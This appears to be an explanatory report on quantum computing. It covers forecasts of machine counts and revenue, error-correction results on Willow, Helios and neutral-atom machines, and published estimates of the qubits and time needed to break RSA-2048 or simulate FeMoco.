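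SpinQ's later estimates are no more consistent. *The Surprising Global Footprint of Quantum Computers in 2025* (2025) forecast over 100 operational systems by the end of that year, ranging from desktop units to "million-qubit research prototypes", which don't exist. *How Many Quantum Computers Are There in 2026?* (2026) put the figure at several hundred by August 2026, a substantial portion of them teaching machines. SpinQ sells teaching machines, so it has a commercial reason to count them.

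The table shows how the required pace depends on the starting count.

| What counts | Starting number | Needed per year for 2,000 | Needed per year for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines sold or leased | 162 in March 2026 | about 390 | about 1,020 |
| The same, plus all of IBM's deployed systems | about 240 in mid-2026, after removing overlap | about 370 to 390 | about 1,000 to 1,060 |
| SpinQ's estimate, with teaching devices and unfinished machines | about 1,000 in March 2025 | about 170 | about 690 |

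Starting from SpinQ's broadest count, growth of about 13% a year would bring the total to 2,000 quantum computers. Cheap devices could account for all of that growth. A thousand of SpinQ's two-qubit Geminis, at under $50,000 each, would cost less than an average IBM deal. They would raise the world total by a thousand without adding any useful computing power.

### Other forecasts

*Quantum Computing Market 2026-2046*, by the market research firm IDTechEx, also forecasts the number of installed machines of each hardware type. Its method is more explicit than McKinsey's. IDTechEx estimates when each type will be ready for commercial use and how large the potential market is, then converts this demand into hardware sales, allowing for cloud customers sharing machines. It expects the first commercial uses for specific applications before 2030 and more versatile machines by about 2034, close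 to the date in McKinsey's warning. IDTechEx advertises only the revenue totals and sells the machine counts to its customers.

Those totals have risen quickly. IDTechEx's 2025 to 2045 edition forecast a market of over $10 billion by 2045. The next edition forecast over $21 billion by 2046, and the latest forecasts $29.8 billion by 2047, as IT-Online's *Trends to watch for in the race for commercial quantum computing* (2026) reports. At the 30% annual growth IDTechEx originally assumed, two more years would have raised $10 billion to only about $17 billion. The rest of the increase must come from new assumptions or definitions.

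Analysts disagree about the current size of the market. The research firm Gartner forecasts revenue of $870 million for 2026, up 22.9% from 2025, according to IT-Online's *Revenue to hit $1bn as quantum breakthroughs advance* (2026). This implies about $710 million in 2025. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates more than $1 billion for 2025, while *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026), from the US industry consortium QED-C, estimates $1.4 billion. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in which services they include.

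Past forecasts have often been too high. In August 2023, the research firm IDC (2023) expected customers to spend $7.6 billion on quantum computing in 2027, already considerably less than it had forecast in 2021. Gartner now expects $1.1 billion for 2027, about a seventh as much, though the two firms may not measure quite the same thing.

Another consultancy, BCG, admitted in 2024 that its near-term assumptions had been "overly optimistic". Hardware problems had persisted, and classical computers, including AI, had competed more strongly than expected. BCG now expected quantum computers to create $100 million to $500 million of value a year for their users until 2030. Their makers' revenue was already approaching $1 billion a year, so customers were spending more than they could expect to get back soon. Governments placed more than half the orders. BCG nevertheless kept its forecast of a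 $90 billion to $170 billion market for providers by 2040. McKinsey's experts had also been too hopeful in 2020, when they thought pioneers in finance and some other industries might start to get significant value by 2025. Both firms sell advice to companies, and Hazan and colleagues used their forecast to urge business leaders to develop a quantum strategy immediately.

Revenue forecasts provide another check on the machine count. At the median price of $10 million, 390 machines a year would cost $3.9 billion. For 2028, QED-C forecasts a total market of about $3.1 billion and McKinsey up to $4.4 billion. McKinsey's upper figure would cover the machines only if customers spent almost nothing on cloud access, software or services. Buying 1,020 machines a year would cost over $10 billion, more than twice McKinsey's upper figure. BCG expected a market of only $1 billion to $2 billion in 2030.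 The original forecast of 2,000 to 5,000 machines could therefore be right only if machines are much cheaper, the market is much larger than most analysts expect, or the definition is broad enough to include classroom devices.

### What a count can show

The number of quantum computers is a reasonable guide to how many institutions want their own and how many the industry can build, but a poor one to what the machines can compute. Twenty separate 100-qubit computers can run twenty small programs at once, but they can't run one program that needs 2,000 entangled qubits unless they are linked in a way that preserves their quantum states.

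Extra machines don't do much about errors either. If one operation in a thousand fails, 5,000 computers each running the same 10,000-operation program would need four or five rounds on average to produce one error-free run. Doubling the length of the program would raise that to almost 100,000 rounds, and useful programs are far longer. A single fault-tolerant computer could run programs that all 5,000 together could not, so the number of logical qubits and the number of operations they can complete are better measures of progress than the number of computers.

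The number of quantum computers could even stall while the machines become more capable. Gartner expects more than half of quantum computing start-ups to go out of business by 2030, as the market rejects types of hardware that can't achieve fault tolerance. Cloud access also lets many users share a few good machines. IBM says more than 340 organisations belong to the network that uses its computers, roughly twice the number of machines in the public record of sales and leases.

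## What laboratories have shown about error correction

Laboratories can now build logical qubits with lower error rates than the physical qubits inside them. In October 2026, the best one failed about five times per million rounds of error correction, but it was only storing a quantum state. Error rates are higher when logical qubits are used to compute, and companies that announce large numbers of logical qubits are often counting much weaker ones.

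### How the surface code works

Most error-correction experiments on superconducting chips use the surface code, because it needs connections only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid. Data qubits hold the encoded state, and check qubits sit between them. The smallest version that can correct any single error has nine data qubits in a three-by-three square and eight check qubits. The machine repeats the same cycle throughout a calculation:

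1. Each check qubit interacts with the data qubits next to it, four in the middle of the grid and two at the edges.
2. The machine measures only the check qubits. Half of them respond to data qubits flipping between 0 and 1, and the other half to changes of sign.
3. The machine compares each result with the one from the previous cycle. If a data qubit flips, the checks beside it change and stay changed. A faulty measurement changes one check for one cycle.
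4. A decoder, which is a program on a classical computer, works out which errors most probably caused the changes.

According to *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026), a plan for the US Department of Energy, a quantum computer can track the correction in software and adjust later operations to match, so it doesn't have to flip the faulty qubits back.

The code distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can alter the logical qubit without changing any check. In the surface code these errors form an unbroken line across the grid, so d is the grid's width. The decoder can fail with fewer than d errors. If four of the seven data qubits in a line across a distance-7 grid flip, the checks look the same as if the other three had flipped. Three errors are more likely than four, so the decoder flips those three, which completes the line and alters the logical qubit. A distance-7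 code can therefore correct any three errors, but not every set of four.

A surface code of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, or 2d² − 1 in total.

### The threshold and the scaling rule

A larger code does better than a smaller one only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, describes encoding above that threshold as "self defeating".

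For the surface code, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.7% to 1.1% per operation, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026). The paper's simulations show why error rates need to be well below the threshold. With a physical error rate of 0.5%, a distance-17 code's error rate was only about 15 times lower than a distance-3 code's, although it needs 577 qubits instead of 17. At physical error rates of 3% or more, codes of every size approached a failure rate of 50%, which is no better than chance.

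Below the threshold, the logical error rate per cycle follows an approximate rule:

ε<sub>d</sub> ∝ (p / p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

Here p is the physical error rate and p<sub>th</sub> is the threshold. The exponent is the number of errors it takes to make the decoder fail, which is four at distance 7. Raising the distance by two adds one to the exponent, so it divides the logical error rate by p<sub>th</sub>/p, the error suppression factor Λ. Λ is 2 if the physical error rate is half the threshold, and 10 if it is a tenth.

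### Willow as a worked example

Google's researchers tested the rule on their Willow chip in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Their distance-7 code used 101 of the chip's 105 qubits: 49 data qubits, 48 check qubits and four that helped remove "leakage", in which a qubit enters a state that is neither 0 nor 1. They compared it with distance-5 and distance-3 codes on parts of the same chip. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit kept its state for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit.

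Reaching one error in a million cycles would require cutting the error rate by a further factor of 1,430. Each step that increases the code distance by two reduces the error rate. Nine more steps would divide it by about 940 and ten by about 2,010, so ten are needed. That would raise the distance from 7 to 27, which takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit. At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, that logical qubit would still fail every second or two.

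A larger suppression factor greatly reduces the number of qubits needed. Starting from the same error rate at distance 7, a factor of 4 would require distance 19 and 721 qubits, while a factor of 12 would require distance 13 and 337 qubits. Better hardware would save even more qubits because it also lowers the starting error rate. If Google halved all of Willow's physical error rates, then under the rule Λ would double to 4.28 and the distance-7 error rate would fall sixteenfold. Distance 15, with 449 qubits, would be enough.

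These calculations assume that the rule holds well beyond the distances Google tested. The researchers looked for hidden limits by running a simpler code, which catches only one kind of error, at distances up to 29. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit around 30 neighbouring qubits at once. The researchers couldn't explain these bursts, which keep the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion cycles. That rate is low enough for a million-cycle calculation but too high for the longest ones.

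The team decoded the distance-7 results after the runs finished. A working computer has to decode during the computation, because some logical gates depend on the latest corrections. On a separate 72-qubit chip, Google's decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles, with an average delay of 63 microseconds.

### Superconducting machines since Willow

By November 2025, Google had reduced the distance-7 error rate to 0.077%. Its paper *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) describes a learning program that adjusts more than a thousand control settings in response to detected errors. The program removed about 20% of the logical errors that remained after experts had tuned the chip. Other improvements, including a newer decoder, also lowered the error rate. If Λ stayed at 2.14, a logical qubit with one error in a million cycles would now need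 distance 25 and 1,249 physical qubits.

Logical gates are further behind. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes gates performed on a 107-qubit chip at the University of Science and Technology of China by merging, splitting and reshaping distance-3 patches of surface code. The controlled-NOT gate took six cycles and had a fidelity of 0.643, where 1 means a perfect match with the ideal gate. The Hadamard gate reached 0.854. Errors in preparing and measuring the test states account for part of the shortfall, but good physical two-qubit gates reach 0.999. The experiment shows that the method works, but the codes are still too small for it to be useful.

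Researchers can also run these tests on IBM machines over the cloud. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors fell as code distance rose on selected parts of an IBM Nighthawk chip. In *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), a team entangled logical qubits with error rates well below 1% per round, but had to work around defective parts of the chip. The team puts the target for a large machine at one error in 100 million or better.

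### Helios and the lowest error rates

The lowest error rates come from Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine. It has 98 barium ions and can bring any two of them together (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, *Helios*, 2025), so its error-correcting codes don't have to rely on links between neighbours.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Helios to test colour codes, relatives of the surface code that need fewer data qubits for the same distance and make some logical gates easier. With check qubits included, the codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 used 13, 37 and 73 ions. Their error rates were about 550, 38 and 5 per million cycles, which gives a suppression factor of about 12. A series of laser pulses that returned leaked ions to their proper states helped keep the rates low, cutting the logical error rate eightfold at distance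 5.

The distance-7 result rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million. Going from distance 5 to 7 reduced errors by a factor of seven or eight, not 12, though with so few failures the difference may be chance. Even at the lower factor, distance 9 would bring the error rate below one in a million with 121 physical qubits, compared with the 1,457 calculated from Willow's original results.

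Helios is much slower, however. The team's neural-network decoders took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle, about a tenth of the time Helios took to produce new check results. Each Helios cycle therefore takes several milliseconds, during which Willow could complete thousands of its own.

Quantinuum's researchers also ran sequences of up to 209 random two-qubit gates. The error rate was about 95 per 100,000 gates on bare ions and 7 per 100,000 on distance-5 logical qubits. The physicist Steven Flammia, who wasn't involved, told New Scientist that it isn't yet known whether errors will stay as low in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*. Helios can't test gates between distance-7 qubits, because two of them would need 146 ions.

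The gate tests were also limited to Clifford gates, such as Hadamard and controlled-NOT. These are relatively easy to protect, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any calculation that uses only them. A quantum computer needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, which most designs supply through specially prepared "magic states". Lavasani and colleagues name accurate magic states and live decoding as the next steps.

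Complete programs have had higher error rates than tests of their separate parts would suggest. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026), researchers ran complete algorithms on Helios and an older Quantinuum machine. One algorithm used 14 magic states and 28 two-qubit gates. Each component failed about once in a thousand uses, which suggested a total error of 1% to 4%, but the measured error was substantially higher. Adding two rounds of error correction improved the results, but adding four could make them worse.

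Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 30,000 physical qubits. UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record* reports that the company estimates 900,000 for a superconducting rival. The actual gap may be smaller. With a suppression factor of 12, each logical qubit would need a code distance of about 19 to 21, or 271 to 331 data qubits. Separate check qubits would roughly double the total to between 54,000 and 66,000, so Quantinuum seems either to have left them out or to have assumed that logical qubits share them.

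### Neutral atoms

Neutral-atom machines can hold and move hundreds of qubits, but they tend to lose atoms during a calculation, particularly when measuring them. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) describes a machine with up to 448 atoms. Its distance-5 surface code had an error rate 2.14 times lower than its distance-3 code, the same factor as Willow's. The test lasted only four rounds, and the team measured the check atoms after all the gates had finished, so longer calculations done this way would need more atoms.

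Atom Computing, a hardware maker, addressed this problem in *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026). The toric code resembles a surface code whose opposite edges are joined. For up to 90 cycles, the company's machine measured check atoms, swapped the roles of data and check atoms so that it could cool them all, and replaced lost atoms from a reservoir that it refilled during the run. In tests of up to eight cycles, using 64 atoms instead of 32 reduced one type of logical error from 0.74% to 0.56% per cycle. The lower rate is still about a thousand times that of Helios's best logical qubit, but the method for replacing atoms removes an obstacle to long calculations.

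The table compares experiments that didn't discard runs in which the checks found errors.

| Machine | Physical qubits used | Logical qubits | Logical error rate | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | 101 | 1 | 0.143% per cycle | up to 250 cycles of storage |
| Chinese 107-qubit chip, 2026 | up to 107 | 2 | about 36% per controlled-NOT, including test errors | one gate, six cycles |
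| Helios, storage, 2026 | 73 | 1 | 0.0005% per cycle | 20 cycles |
| Helios, gates, 2026 | 74 | 2 | 0.007% per two-qubit gate | up to 209 gates |
| Atom Computing, 2026 | 64 | 1 | 0.56% per cycle | up to 8 cycles |

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) sets a million reliable operations (a megaquop) as the next goal for these machines. That requires an error rate of about one per million logical gates, roughly 70 times lower than in the best test on Helios.

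### Codes that need fewer physical qubits

A patch of surface code holds one logical qubit, while a block of a quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) code can hold many. "Low-density" means that each qubit interacts with only a limited number of others during a cycle, however large the code is. *Spacetime-Efficient and Hardware-Compatible Complex Quantum Logic Units in qLDPC Codes* (2026) points out that the surface code also fits this definition. Other qLDPC codes save space by using checks that connect distant qubits.

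The best-known example is the gross code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12, according to *Optimizing Logical Mappings for Quantum Low-Density Parity Check Codes* (2026). Check qubits bring the total to 288. *Syndrome extraction for quantum LDPC codes in silicon* (2026) cites an estimate that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 qubits to protect the same 12 logical qubits if one physical operation in a thousand fails. The gross code's threshold is about 0.7%, close to the surface code's.

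The long-range connections are hard to build on superconducting chips, where most qubits have fixed links to their neighbours. Trapped ions are more flexible. Tham, Goldman and Debnath (2026), in *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, ran eight codes on one trapped-ion machine without altering it. One code held four logical qubits in 18 physical ones, with an error rate up to nine times lower than a similar code in an earlier superconducting experiment.

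In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) used Quantinuum's Helix code, another compact design, to store two logical qubits in 20 data qubits on Helios. Each logical qubit had about 46 errors per million cycles. Two-qubit Clifford gates failed 28 times per 100,000, compared with about 120 for bare ions. For storage alone, the neutral-atom company QuEra has reduced the overhead to about two physical qubits per logical qubit, according to the review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026). The review also warns that moving from storage to protected computation still requires substantial work.

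### Why counts of logical qubits are not comparable

In September 2026, the hardware maker Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the qubits used a distance-2 code. Such a code can detect an error but not locate it, so the operator can only discard the run and start again. This quickly becomes impractical as calculations get longer.

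Discarding even a few runs can greatly reduce the error rate. When Berthusen and colleagues threw out the 0.4% of runs with the lowest decoder confidence, the Helix code's error rate fell to a fifth of what it had been. Published error rates are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers report what share of runs they kept.

News reports often miss this distinction. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reported that IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 "error corrected" logical qubits. The calculation was large, with 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, and encoding reduced the effective error rate to about a tenth of the physical one. But *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) explains that the accuracy figure for this kind of experiment applies to the runs the researchers keep.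 The result therefore doesn't show that 70 logical qubits could run for as long as a user wants.

Code size also matters. The largest neutral-atom demonstration had up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4, according to *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026). A distance-4 code can correct any single error but may fail to correct two. Helios can hold only one distance-7 colour-code qubit at a time, but that qubit can survive any three errors.

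Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, proposed a stricter definition to make such results easier to compare. They work for Microsoft and the start-up Qolab, both of which are developing quantum hardware. A scalable logical qubit has to meet four conditions:

1. The machine corrects its errors repeatedly throughout the calculation.
2. It supports a complete set of fault-tolerant gates, with decoding fast enough for later steps to depend on earlier measurements.
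3. Its error rate falls predictably as the machine devotes more physical qubits to it.
4. There is a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of them without making them less reliable.

The last condition also requires that the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grow no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the logical error rate. Taken literally, this would exclude the surface code, because its distance grows with that logarithm and its qubit count grows with the square of the distance. The limit favours qLDPC codes and is probably too strict a test of whether a machine can be useful.

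Willow and Helios both meet the conditions on repeated correction and falling error rates, at least for storage. Neither has met the condition on gates at its lowest error rates, because Willow's distance-7 qubit only stored a state and the colour-code tests on Helios used no T gates or live decoding. The 448-atom machine demonstrated a wider range of operations, but with smaller codes and higher error rates. Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits don't even meet the condition on repeated correction, because a distance-2 code can't correct an error whose location is unknown.

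## How many qubits and how much time useful computations need

Breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption, the usual benchmark for a large quantum computer, would take roughly 1,400 logical qubits and a few billion operations. The leading estimate in 2019 was 20 million physical qubits. Estimates from 2026 range from about 11,000 to 9.5 million, depending on the type of hardware and how soon the answer is needed, with running times from about an hour to about a century. The requirements for quantum chemistry have fallen similarly. Search and optimisation have gained much less, because a quantum computer with only a quadratic speedup may have to run for years before it overtakes ordinary chips.

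### How a resource estimate is made

Estimates of the qubits and time needed start from the algorithm. Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how soon a sequence repeats. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the number 77. Dividing successive powers of 18 by 77 gives a sequence of remainders: 18, 16, 57 and so on. The remainder first returns to 1 at the 30th power. The 15th power, half of 30, leaves a remainder of 43, and the numbers on either side of 43 share factors with 77, since 42 is divisible by 7 and 44 by 11. For a 617-digit number, finding the length of the cycle is the hard step, and the only one that needs a quantum computer. Most of the quantum computer's work is arithmetic, because it has to compute these powers for a superposition of exponents.

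Quantum arithmetic relies on the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Like the T gate, it uses up magic states, which are slow to produce, so researchers usually count Toffoli or T gates and treat other gates as cheap. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* *noisy qubits*, shows each stage of the calculation for a superconducting machine:

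1. **Logical qubits.** The algorithm uses about 1,400. Of these, 1,280 hold the exponent and are idle most of the time.
2. **Operations.** It needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over nine or so separate runs, because one run doesn't give enough information to find the factors.
3. **Error rate.** A run lasts about 12 hours and occupies up to 1,600 logical qubits, including workspace. At one error-correction cycle per microsecond, that gives about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> opportunities for a logical error. If the error rate is 10<sup>−15</sup> per logical qubit per cycle, 93% of runs avoid one.
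4. **Code.** With one error per thousand physical operations, a distance-25 surface code reaches this rate. It takes 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, including gaps between patches. Idle qubits can use a denser code that takes 430.
5. **Physical qubits.** The idle logical qubits take about 550,000 physical qubits, the active ones 177,000, and the area for making magic states and performing gates 170,000. The total is just under 900,000, which Gidney rounds up to a million.
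6. **Time.** The machine produces the magic state for one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. Adding up all the additions and table lookups gives 12 hours per run and about five days in total, which Gidney rounds up to a week.

The required error rate is about five billion times lower than that of the best logical qubit on Quantinuum's Helios machine.

### Falling estimates for RSA

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with links only between neighbours. They also assumed that one physical operation in a thousand would fail, that an error-correction cycle would take one microsecond, and that the control system would take ten microseconds to react to a measurement. To factor an n-bit number, their method uses slightly more than 3n logical qubits and 0.3n<sup>3</sup> Toffoli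 gates. A 2,048-bit number requires about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates.

Gidney kept the same hardware assumptions in 2025, so the reduction to under a million qubits came from better methods. The most important was a way of doing the arithmetic that three French cryptographers published in 2024. A large number can be represented by its remainders after division by several small primes. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. The computer can work with one small prime at a time and add each result to a short running total that keeps only the leading digits, so it never has to store a whole 2,048-bit result. The cryptographers' version needed about two trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced that more than a hundredfold. The denser code for idle qubits and a more compact way to make magic states reduced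 the number of qubits further.

The smaller 2025 design takes five days to run, compared with eight hours for the 2019 design. Multiplying physical qubits by running time gives about 4.5 million qubit-days for the 2025 design and 6.7 million for the 2019 one, so much of the reduction in size came from spreading the work over a longer time.

In 2026, researchers turned to qLDPC codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. The paper comes from Iceberg Quantum, a company that designs such architectures. The estimate keeps the microsecond cycle and the error rate of one in a thousand, but the design needs links between qubits that are not immediate neighbours. With a millisecond cycle, which is more typical of atoms and ions, finishing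 in a month would take 9.5 million qubits at the same error rate, or 2.7 million at a tenth of that rate.

Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, went further by using codes that store about three logical qubits for every ten data qubits. The team, from the start-up Oratomic and Caltech, designed a neutral-atom machine with 13,255 physical qubits that could run the algorithm for RSA-2048. But it would perform Toffoli gates one at a time, averaging about 0.13 seconds each, so Gidney's 6.5 billion gates would take about 27 years. A version with 11,033 qubits would need about a century. A version with 102,000 qubits might finish in 97 days by performing over a thousand Toffoli gates at once, though the team calls the 97-day estimate preliminary. All three versions assume a one-millisecond cycle, but a recent experiment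 took several milliseconds per cycle. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in a suitable array, but haven't yet computed with an array that large.

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) is more cautious. It acknowledges that dense codes could reduce the requirement to 100,000 qubits or fewer, but says the difficulty of operating on these codes would probably add substantial time. It recommends planning for several hundred thousand qubits.

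The lowest estimate with a running time of days, 22,593 physical qubits for 3.14 days, comes from Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French hardware company Alice & Bob. Finishing in 1.25 hours would take about 611,000 qubits. Alice & Bob makes "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that very rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the error-correcting code can mainly correct errors that change the sign of an amplitude. The estimate assumes that a qubit lasts about 100 years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only an hour, the requirement would double to about 45,000 qubits.

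Algorithms are also still improving. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used large language models to search for better circuits. They reduced the count to 978 million Toffoli gates, but the circuit needs 2,433 logical qubits. The largest reduction came from letting one table lookup serve up to 24 primes instead of one. Some of the shortcuts cause an error only about once in ten billion cases, too rarely for random tests to detect, so the team calculated limits on the error rate. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, also shared lookups between primes. They needed 15% to 46% fewer Toffoli gates than Gidney's best designs of similar size, but note that the time saved depends on the hardware.

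### The same exercise for a molecule

The benchmark for chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. It forms the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme some microbes use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The task is to find the cluster's ground-state energy, the lowest energy its electrons can have. The electrons affect one another so strongly that standard approximations work badly.

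According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), an early method needed only 111 logical qubits for a model with 54 orbitals (the states that electrons can occupy), but about 10<sup>15</sup> T gates. At one gate every 25 microseconds, that would take almost 800 years. Later methods needed 1,137 logical qubits but only 340 million gates, which would take about 2.4 hours at the same rate. They used ten times as many logical qubits to reduce the number of gates by a factor of three million, whereas RSA researchers had accepted more gates to reduce the number of qubits.

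The later methods describe the interactions between electrons more compactly and extract the energy in fewer steps. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025) estimates that the smaller model would take 3.2 million physical qubits and 2.7 hours, with the same error rate and cycle time as in Gidney's estimate. A more detailed model with 76 orbitals would take 4.5 million qubits and 8.6 hours. An earlier method would have needed 2 days for the smaller model and 12 days for the larger. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) reports speedups of 278 and 427 times over two older approaches. These come from combining a more compact description with a machine layout that leaves fewer qubits idle. For cat qubits, *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 6,808 physical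 qubits and 23.6 hours for the smaller model.

These figures matter only if ordinary computers can't do the same calculations. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) compares quantum estimates with actual runs of a leading classical method, which keeps only the most important arrangements of the electrons. On FeMoco, the classical runs didn't reach the accuracy chemists need, so it is a plausible target for a quantum computer, although a different classical method might succeed. A single energy also isn't enough to explain a reaction. Chemists may need energies for tens or hundreds of arrangements of the atoms, according to McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues in *The Fast for the Curious* (2025). A hundred runs of 2.7 hours each would take about 11 days.

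### Requirements can fall faster than hardware grows

| Task and estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli or T gates | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048, Gidney, 2025 | 1,400 | 6.5 billion | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 1,433 | 7.3 billion | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.1 days |
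| FeMoco, 54 orbitals, early method | 111 | 10<sup>15</sup> | over 500,000 | about 800 years at 25 microseconds per gate |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals, 2025 | 1,137 | 340 million | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2026, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell at least 200-fold, from 20 million to under 100,000, with no change in the assumed error rate or cycle time. Google's leading chip went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, with Willow. Measured in qubits, most of the progress towards breaking RSA therefore came from better algorithms and error-correcting codes. A forecast that extrapolates hardware growth but holds the qubit requirement fixed will tend to predict too late a date.

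The estimated number of physical qubits needed can't keep falling at this rate. Cain and colleagues think denser codes might halve the number of qubits in their smallest designs, but that much larger savings would require more compact algorithms or more accurate physical qubits. They see more room to reduce running times. A machine with fewer qubits may be harder to build if it needs long-range connections or qubits that go a century without flipping. Many of the lowest estimates come from companies that hope to sell the designs or the hardware.

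Other applications differ widely in the qubits and time they need. McArdle and colleagues, who work at Amazon's quantum computing centre, estimated the requirements of a range of published algorithms under similar assumptions. Simulating a small system of interacting spins would need about 87,000 physical qubits and two seconds. Pricing financial options would need 29 million qubits and 3.7 days, and finding the ground-state energy of a solid material would need nearly three billion qubits and 14 years. One method for choosing an investment portfolio would take over 10<sup>17</sup> years, though newer techniques could shorten that substantially. Most of these times are for a single run, and many applications need repeated runs.

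*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* estimates that the first practical uses will need between a million and a billion reliable operations, and that broad use in chemistry, materials and code-breaking will need between a billion and a trillion. By comparison, the two-qubit logical gates on Helios fail about once in 14,000 operations.

### Why quadratic speedups take so long to pay off

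According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, a 2025 workshop report, quantum computers are unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than classical ones, so any speed advantage has to come from needing fewer operations. Factoring large numbers takes so many fewer operations on a quantum computer that the machine's slowness doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal for algorithms that offer only a quadratic speedup.

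Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out when a quadratic quantum speedup saves time. Suppose a quantum algorithm evaluates a function M times and a classical one evaluates it M<sup>2</sup> times. If each evaluation takes t<sub>Q</sub> on the quantum computer and t<sub>C</sub> on the classical one, the two finish together when M = t<sub>Q</sub>/t<sub>C</sub>, after a break-even time of t<sub>Q</sub><sup>2</sup>/t<sub>C</sub>. Doubling the time for a quantum evaluation therefore quadruples the break-even time.

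The team assumed that one Toffoli gate in a distance-30 surface code takes 170 microseconds and that a simple operation on a classical processor core takes a third of a nanosecond. If the function takes only 100 such operations, the quantum computer breaks even with one core after 2.4 hours. A more realistic example is simulated annealing, which searches for a good solution by making random changes and gradually accepting fewer that make things worse. For a problem with 512 variables, one step would take 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the core, so breaking even would take 320 days. Against classical hardware a thousand times faster, breaking even would take 880 years.

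Larger speedups change the result. With a quartic speedup, in which the classical computer needs M<sup>4</sup> evaluations where the quantum computer needs M, the annealing example would break even in under five hours against classical hardware a million times faster than one core. Nobody expects a quartic speedup for that problem, but a few other problems have one. The whole team, including Hartmut Neven, worked at Google, so its conclusion that quadratic speedups won't be enough for early machines went against Google's commercial interest.

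Hoefler and colleagues reached the same conclusion from more generous assumptions. On their hypothetical machine, a 16-bit multiplication needs 200 magic states in sequence, which takes two milliseconds, and there is room for only 21 multipliers. It can therefore do only 10,500 multiplications per second, compared with the A100's 195 trillion. A specialised classical chip of the same size could do 550 trillion.

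They then calculated the most work each evaluation could involve if the quantum computer were to overtake the specialised chip within two weeks. The limit is a fifth of one multiplication with a quadratic speedup, 45,800 multiplications with a cubic speedup and 2.8 million with a quartic one. A quadratic speedup would allow 68 simple logical operations on single bits, which is still too few for most useful functions.

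Moving data in and out is a separate problem. At one gigabit per second, the imagined machine would take 22 hours to read ten terabytes once, compared with eight seconds on the A100. A quantum search of a stored database would need access to all the data again in every round. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend looking for problems that involve little data and a lot of computation, preferably with exponential speedups.

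### A worked example

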